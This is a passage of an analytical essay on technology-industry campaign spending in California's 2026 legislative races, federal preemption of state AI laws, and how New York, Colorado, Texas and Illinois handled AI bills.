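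The California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* (2026) makes her claim plausible. With counting unfinished on 9 June, Pulido led Briceño by 2,292 votes, 22,619 to 20,327. She would have been ahead if about 1,150 of his voters, roughly 1.3% of everyone who voted in the race, had chosen her instead. Outside groups had spent over $400 for each vote Pulido received.

But the race was so close that other factors could have decided the order. Pulido's whole lead came from Los Angeles County, which includes Cerritos, while Briceño was 1,354 votes ahead in the rest of the district, so some of his advantage may have been local popularity. Another Democrat, Paul Gonzales, took 4,373 votes, nearly twice Pulido's margin. Briceño's early lead is also less certain because it comes from her own campaign's polling.

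### Assembly District 12

Jackie Elward, a labour organiser and council member in Rohnert Park, north of San Francisco, defeated Marin County supervisor Eric Lucan in November. Both were Democrats. A committee funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires, evidently Grow California, had spent nearly $4 million supporting Lucan, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026).

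The union council complained that one of Grow California's advertisements implied that Elward could be responsible for high petrol prices. Elward made the spending an issue and told volunteers that the race was about workers against corporations. KQED's *Jackie Elward Declares Victory in North Bay Assembly Race* (2026) reported that she had 57% of the vote when Lucan conceded the day after the election.

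Elward received 57% of the vote, so the spending clearly failed. Analysts told KQED that it had backfired. That is true only if Elward would have received a smaller share without the spending, which nobody can observe, and Lucan might have lost by more without it.

Elward faced less than half as much outside spending as Briceño. She had only one opponent in November, and voters had months to learn who was paying for the advertisements. Briceño faced several opponents in June and had less than eight weeks to respond. Elward's win therefore fits Culpepper's argument that business does worse once a subject becomes a public dispute, although the two districts also differ in ways unrelated to money.

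### The governor's race and the Republican losses

Technology donors favored Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, for governor. They gave almost $50 million to support him, according to a published summary of Kerr's Guardian article, *Tech billionaires are spending unprecedented sums in California races*. *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election* (Madden, 2026) reported that Mahan still fell short in the June primary.

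A given sum probably has less effect in a race for governor, because voters hear about the candidates from many other sources. The Phoenix Project, a critic of these committees, argues that $1 million matters little in such a campaign but "makes waves" in a local one. Few voters know much about their Assembly candidates, so they may get most of their information from a leaflet.

California Leads also backed several Republicans who lost in November, when Democrats did well across the country. The losing candidates included two incumbents, Senator Tony Strickland and Assemblymember Greg Wallis, and Ed Musgrove, a Senate candidate in San Diego. The committee's strategist, Nathan Click, wouldn't comment on those defeats but said the group was not "taking our foot off the gas for 2028".

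### Did the money decide the races?

Wolffe reported that almost all the candidates the new committees favoured won. This is weaker evidence that the spending worked than it seems, because donors prefer to back likely winners. If a committee supported ten candidates who each already had a 90% chance of winning, nine would win on average even if its advertisements had no effect.

Counting only wins in November also makes the technology donors' record look a good deal better, because it leaves out candidates who lost in June. The donors' preferred candidates mostly lost in the primaries, according to KQED's *Silicon Valley Spent Millions on California's Primaries with Mixed Results*. That count included races outside the Legislature, such as Mahan's, so it doesn't contradict the November results.

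Political analysts told KQED that the committees mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. That is some reason to doubt the money's importance, but it could still have affected which Democrat won. When two Democrats compete, voters can't use the party label to choose between them, so advertising may matter more than usual. CalMatters' *Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026) found that outside groups were concentrating on districts with such contests and on those where either party could win.

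The primary may be the important contest in such districts. For example, Scott Sakakihara, a Union City council member, received $3.41 million of support from technology committees and investors in the Senate District 10 primary and eliminated two rivals, according to *Silicon Valley PACs’ $50M Investment in Legislative Moderates Paid Off* (2026), San Jose Inside's version of Wolffe's article. He won the seat in November.

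A committee could use an experiment to estimate the effect of its spending. It would list 20 similar contests between Democrats, choose ten at random and spend only on those. It would then compare the average vote share of its preferred candidates in the two groups. A committee that wants to win has little reason to do this. The next best evidence would be independent polls taken before and after the spending, both in districts that received it and in similar districts that didn't.

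To test the effect on law, researchers could instead compare the votes on AI bills of legislators from districts where a technology-backed candidate barely won with those of legislators from districts where one barely lost. Luck decides many close races, so the two sets of districts should otherwise be much alike. Nine winners are too few for this comparison, and they haven't cast any legislative votes yet.

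### What nine legislators and a warning could change

Nine legislators are a small part of the 120-member Legislature, but they could matter on a close bill. SB 1047 passed the Assembly with 48 votes, seven more than it needed, so losing eight supporters would have defeated it. AB 1064, the stricter chatbot bill, got 60 votes and would have passed with nine fewer. The new members would change fewer than nine votes in either house, because they are split between the two and some may have replaced legislators who already voted with business. They could have more effect in committee, where one or two votes can stop or narrow a bill.

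The warning effect is harder to detect, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record. Briceño's defeat would worry any Democrat who relies on union support and hopes to run for another office. However, legislators had seen the spending in her race by June 2026 and still passed the child safety, workplace and data centre bills in August. Any fear the money caused was too weak to stop those bills, though it could have made some members more willing to accept late amendments.

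In New York, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. Three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million to support him, and he finished a close second in the June primary. Other legislators could see his loss as a warning, or they could see the spending on his behalf as a sign that sponsoring a safety law attracts more than enough money to answer the attacks.

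### Spending by groups that favour regulation

A committee belonging to Public First Action supplied most of the money behind Bores, spending $13 million on his race. Public First Action says it supports state AI legislation and opposes federal efforts to freeze it without adequate safeguards. The group had raised $80 million by June, half of it from Anthropic, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group formed in June, says its backers include union members, AI safety researchers and current and former OpenAI employees.

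The campaigns Jenkins describes these groups running were mostly in races for Congress, with some in the race for governor of Florida, so they did little to offset Meta's and Google's spending on California's Legislature. TechEquity, a California nonprofit that wants stricter AI rules, spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy in 2025, while Meta put 100 times as much into its own committee. TechEquity's political arm ran an advertisement showing caricatures of Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Jeff Bezos on a mock Mount Rushmore.

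Unions were the main counterweight to technology interests in the state. They supplied volunteers as well as money, and most of the canvassers KQED met at one of Elward's October events were union members. Unions want stricter rules on layoffs and workplace surveillance, but a legislator elected with their help may not put much effort into a bill on frontier models.

### Governor-elect Xavier Becerra

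Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, easily beat the Republican Steve Hilton in the November election for governor and takes office in January 2027. Eight months earlier, he had polled so badly that people pressed him to drop out, according to *It's official* (Kuang, 2026). Party insiders and interest groups backed him after the leading Democrat left the race in April over sexual assault allegations.

Technology donors' heavy spending on Mahan suggests that Becerra wasn't their first choice, and he won without owing them as much as Mahan would have. Any money they gave him after June would be hard to interpret, because by then he was the presumptive winner, and companies often donate to likely winners to gain access.

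Becerra made few specific commitments during the campaign. CalMatters' *Xavier Becerra is California’s next governor* (2026) reported that many details of his policies were still unknown, though he was open to new taxes. He seems willing to confront a technology company, since he joined the federal antitrust suit against Google in 2020 as California's attorney general. But that is weak evidence of whether he would sign a bill on frontier AI safety.

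Kuang thought that under Becerra the state was unlikely to depart much from Newsom's policies. That leaves Becerra's approach to AI unclear, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but was promoting emergency shutdown powers two years later. Becerra hasn't had to choose between those positions, but bills based on the November recommendations would force him to decide whether developers must accept independent testing and whether a state official should be able to turn off a model.

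## Federal preemption and the choices of other states

Congress could settle some of these questions before Becerra does. A valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), so a company that loses a fight over a California law can still ask Congress for a weaker rule or a single national one. Several other states with much less of an AI industry to lose have also tried to regulate AI, and the fate of their bills is a rough test of how much California's dependence on the industry explains the fate of its own.

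### Express and implied preemption

Preemption is express when a federal statute bars states from regulating a subject. It is implied when the statute contains no such bar, but a company can't obey both the federal and state laws or the state law obstructs the federal law's purpose.

Suppose a federal law requires AI developers to report accidents to a federal agency. If the law also bars states from requiring such reports, it expressly preempts California's reporting rule. If it requires developers to keep the reports secret while California requires them to publish them, developers can't comply with both laws, and a court would find implied preemption. But if California only requires its own copy and federal law doesn't forbid that, developers can report to both governments, so California's rule would probably survive.

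Congress can also choose whether federal law is a floor or a ceiling. A floor, which Newsom has asked for, sets minimum duties and lets states add to them. A ceiling prevents states from adding duties, and companies that want uniform rules need a ceiling.

### The executive order of December 2025

In 2025 Congress considered a budget provision that would have preempted state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and Congress later declined to include a similar moratorium in the annual defence bill, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026).

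President Trump then directed his own agencies to sue states, withhold money and develop federal rules, in an executive order he signed on 11 December (Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A president can't preempt state law by order, and this one doesn't claim to, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Issues Order Pledging to Withhold BEAD Funds From States* noted.

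Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that the agencies had missed three deadlines in March. The notice on broadband money had still not appeared in late September, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026).

| What the order called for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits against state AI laws | Justice Department joined a case against Colorado in April 2026 and backed one against Minnesota in August |
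| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | Missed its March deadline |
| Denial of some broadband money to listed states | No notice by late September |
| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that alter AI's truthful outputs | Proposal in July |
| Federal Communications Commission inquiry into a national disclosure standard | Due only after the Commerce Department's list |
| Proposal for a federal law | Four pages, in March |

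The Colorado case was the first in which the Justice Department intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's law on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument would be hard to use against SB 53, which doesn't address discrimination. The department also took xAI's side in the Minnesota case, which concerns a ban on software that makes fake nude images, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026).

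The Federal Trade Commission's theory relies on implied preemption by the federal law that prohibits companies from deceiving consumers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the commission thinks a company might deceive its users if it quietly adjusts a model's answers to satisfy a state law, and that a law requiring this may be invalid. The law firm expects states to reply that companies can follow such laws and tell users so. EPIC (2026) argued that the commission has no authority to preempt state laws.

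The commission has little basis for objecting to SB 53, because the law requires companies to publish their safety plans and doesn't require them to change their models' answers. The executive order also objects to laws that compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which is the more likely ground for challenging a transparency law.

The money at stake is small for California. In November 2026 the state's utilities commission accepted $1.4 billion of federal broadband funding but told the Commerce Department that the grant's vague terms didn't override state laws. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave this position little weight. It is unclear whether the terms could affect AI laws, but the one-time $1.4 billion is only about 0.6% of a year's general revenue, and a tenth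 of the tax that ten technology companies withhold each year on stock pay. The order also directs agencies to consider attaching conditions to other grants, which could eventually put more pressure on the state.

### Bills in Congress and voluntary commitments

Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Three drafts matter most for California.

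In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, the draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

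A September draft bill from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Anthropic circulated the third draft privately, and Politico published it on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and some state laws would be overridden. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Wanting a federal law was consistent with the company's position a year earlier, when it supported SB 53 but said it would prefer federal rules. The breadth of the override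 matters more, because Anthropic could use it to escape Californian duties it had opposed.

Companies also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September. By December, according to Reuters, six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because the accord is voluntary, it can't preempt state law. But OpenAI had asked California in 2025 to treat companies with federal safety agreements as compliant with state law, and the accord gives companies a new reason to make that request.

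The drafts differ in which Californian laws they would threaten. SB 53 is about developing frontier models, so the House draft would very probably suspend it. SB 947, on automated firing, regulates employers' use of software and would probably survive. The proposal that Trump ordered had to leave alone otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI. California's chatbot and data centre laws would be fairly safe under that plan, but SB 947 would have no such protection. (These exceptions limit only the proposal to Congress. The Justice Department can still sue over a child safety law.)

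### How a possible federal law changes the bargaining

A company that expects Congress to act has less reason to compromise with California, and more reason to ask for a later start date. Suppose there is a 30% chance each year that Congress will override a new state law. The chance that the law survives long enough to take effect is 70% if it starts after one year, but much lower if it starts after three:

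$$0.7^3 \approx 0.34$$

Two extra years of delay would halve the chance that the law ever applies to anyone. The main protections of both SB 1119 and SB 947 start in July 2027. The late start gives companies time to lobby Congress, but it isn't evidence that anyone was waiting for Congress, because companies also need time to prepare.

Legislators can respond by choosing subjects that Congress is likely to leave to the states. Many of California's strictest laws of 2026 concern children and data centres, two of the areas Trump's order exempted from its proposal, but public anger about both subjects probably explains this focus better than the exemptions do.

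Strict state laws can also make companies more willing to accept federal regulation. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985) that carmakers supported national emission rules in the 1960s because they feared stricter and inconsistent state ones. Congress then let California keep setting its own standards, so the carmakers didn't get full uniformity. On this view, SB 53 and similar laws in other states make a federal safety law more likely, because companies might support one to avoid conflicting state rules even if they don't want strong regulation.

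Preemption has been a fairly weak threat so far. After it lost 99–1, a California legislator could reasonably doubt that Congress would soon spare the companies from state AI laws. The bipartisan drafts of 2026 are more credible because they offer safety rules in exchange for overriding state laws. National election committees on both sides are also spending heavily to influence who gets elected to vote on them.

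### One national standard or many experiments

States passed 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to MultiState figures reported by S&P Global. Trump's adviser David Sacks called the result a "confusing patchwork" and wanted a single federal standard. The administration argues that small companies suffer most because they can't afford lawyers for every state.

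This argument is fairly strong against laws like Colorado's, which applied to a wide range of businesses that use AI for decisions about people. It is weak against SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. A count of 145 laws is also a poor measure of the burden, since a law on a state agency's own software costs private companies almost nothing.

The better argument for a national standard is that the risks cross state borders. An AI-enabled cyberattack could hurt people in every state, but only Californians elect the officials who write California's rules. Two members of Congress complained in a letter cited by S&P Global that New York's frontier AI law made the state a "de facto national regulator". The federal government also has intelligence agencies and can negotiate with other countries.

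Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has had years to act. States can try different rules, and if one fails, it does less damage than a national mistake. When Colorado retreated from its law, for example, other legislatures learned of the model's problems before they had adopted it. A gap in SB 53's definition of an incident became clear in the law's first year, and a federal bill can now avoid it. Companies also have to persuade many legislatures instead of just Congress.

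States learn little from each other if they all pass the same law. Learning from state experiments also requires someone to measure the results, which is difficult while most reports under SB 53 remain confidential.

In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to establish a comprehensive federal framework for AI, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). States could keep their own laws under such a framework if Congress set a floor, which state rules could exceed. A ceiling would bar stricter state rules, but with strong federal duties it might still protect people better than the present state laws. A moratorium on state laws with no federal duties would remove protection.

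### New York's RAISE Act

New York's frontier AI law is the closest match to California's. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the condition that they rewrite much of it.

New York's procedure gave Governor Hochul more flexibility than Governor Newsom had in California. In 2024 Newsom had to sign SB 1047 as it stood or veto it. New York's governor can negotiate "chapter amendments" with legislative leaders after a bill has passed, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She also doesn't have to decide until the bill reaches her desk, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that she used nearly all the time available.

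Hochul's first proposal for amending New York's RAISE Act copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York (2025). Legislators rejected it at first and won back some of what she had removed. The final version, which she signed in March 2026, cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also adopted California's revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

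New York's law is still somewhat stricter than SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a repeat violation can carry a penalty three times as large. The state's financial regulator can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul said the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, an objection similar to Newsom's complaint about breadth. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, had concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). That fits the timing test but doesn't show what either company asked her for.

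New York's budget relies much more on Wall Street than on AI developers. This makes the state a useful comparison with California, though an imperfect one, because bankers' bonuses also depend on the stock market, and by 2025 AI companies were driving much of the market's growth.

### Colorado's delayed law

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in May 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending, and to assess those systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it but criticised its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). He then joined the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor in a letter that promised to revise it, citing the technology industry's concerns.

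Two attempts to agree on changes failed in 2025, so the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. In October 2025, Polis appointed a working group of technology, business, labour and legal leaders. Its proposal replaced the duty of care and the impact assessments with requirements for companies to tell people when AI materially influenced a major decision and to offer human review of adverse decisions. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the new law, said of the outcome that "everybody lost and everybody won", as quoted in KUNC's *Colorado's fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026). The law passed by 57 votes to 6 and 34 to 1 in May 2026, and starts in January 2027.

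xAI's lawsuit came too late to explain the text of the rewrite, although Davis Wright Tremaine lists it among the reasons. The working group published its proposal in mid-March, and the legislature adopted it nearly verbatim, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. xAI sued on 9 April. The suit may have hurried legislators, especially after a judge suspended enforcement of the old law later that month, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Trump's executive order is a more plausible influence on the text, because it singled out Colorado's law while the group was still working.

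Colorado is a better comparison for California's rules on automated decisions than for SB 53. It has no leading frontier developer and taxes everyone's income at a single rate, so its revenue depends less on a few people's stock holdings. Yet Colorado and California's privacy agency ended up with similar rules. Both dropped broader duties under pressure from business and will require notice of automated decisions from January 2027.

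### Texas and Illinois

Texas has no personal income tax, so it collects nothing directly from engineers' stock pay. In December 2024 Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, proposed a bill much like Colorado's first AI law, with a duty of care and impact assessments. After businesses objected, he replaced it in March 2025 with HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed that June. The law mainly bans developing or using AI for certain purposes, such as intentional discrimination or encouraging self-harm. A company usually has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue.

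The bill's author did most of the narrowing before Abbott had to decide on it. Texas was also competing for data centres and company headquarters. A state can defer to companies because it hopes to attract them, so companies can have structural power over a state that does not yet depend on them. Republican opposition to regulation would also explain the result.

The Illinois dispute was mainly about who should pay after a disaster. According to Wired, OpenAI supported SB 3444, a 2026 bill to shield frontier developers from liability for the largest harms, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker's office said that technology companies should not get a full shield. California's SB 1047 would have let courts consider the quality of a company's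 safety plan, whereas under SB 3444 a company could have defended itself largely by having published one. The Illinois case shows that a leading company will seek favourable law in a state where it has little economic weight, but it is poor evidence of how governors respond, because the companies took opposite sides.

### Comparing the states

| State | Strict proposal | What happened to it | Reliance on AI companies |
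|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | Governor vetoed it, then signed the milder SB 53 | High |
| New York | RAISE Act as passed | Governor negotiated it down toward SB 53 | Moderate; finance matters more |
| Colorado | 2024 law on AI discrimination | Governor's working group replaced its main duties | Low |
| Texas | Colorado-style bill | Author narrowed it before passage | Low, but eager for investment |
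| Illinois | Competing bills on liability | State adopted a law similar to SB 53 | Low |

Hochul and Polis both narrowed strong bills although their states had much less to lose than California. This suggests that lobbying and the governor's power over a bill matter more than tax revenue, and that a state may weaken an AI law even if it doesn't depend on the industry. Polis and Newsom also used similar methods, each appointing a group whose proposals became the basis for a milder law.

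Procedure probably explains part of the difference between Newsom's veto and Hochul's signature. If Newsom could have rewritten SB 1047 after it passed, he might have signed something like SB 53 in 2024. Comparing only the outcomes could easily overstate the effect of California's greater dependence on the technology industry.

Dependence may still have made California slightly more cautious than New York, which kept faster incident reports and higher fines for repeat violations. Other states also sued sooner. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more attorneys general did so on 14 October over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users, according to Tech Policy Press. California's suit followed in November, but it concerned an attack in July, so the later date doesn't show reluctance. Congress is also less likely to stop these suits unintentionally, because a ban on state laws about AI development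 might leave general consumer protection law in place.

Five states are too few to separate the effect of revenue from the effects of party, procedure and the governor's own views. The cases also aren't independent, because the same companies lobbied in several of the states, Texas borrowed from Colorado, and New York and Illinois borrowed from California. If California's dependence on revenue from the industry weakened SB 53, it also affected New York's law, because Hochul used SB 53's text. New York doesn't share that dependence, so its law would look like evidence that revenue mattered little in California, even though California's dependence had partly shaped the New York law.
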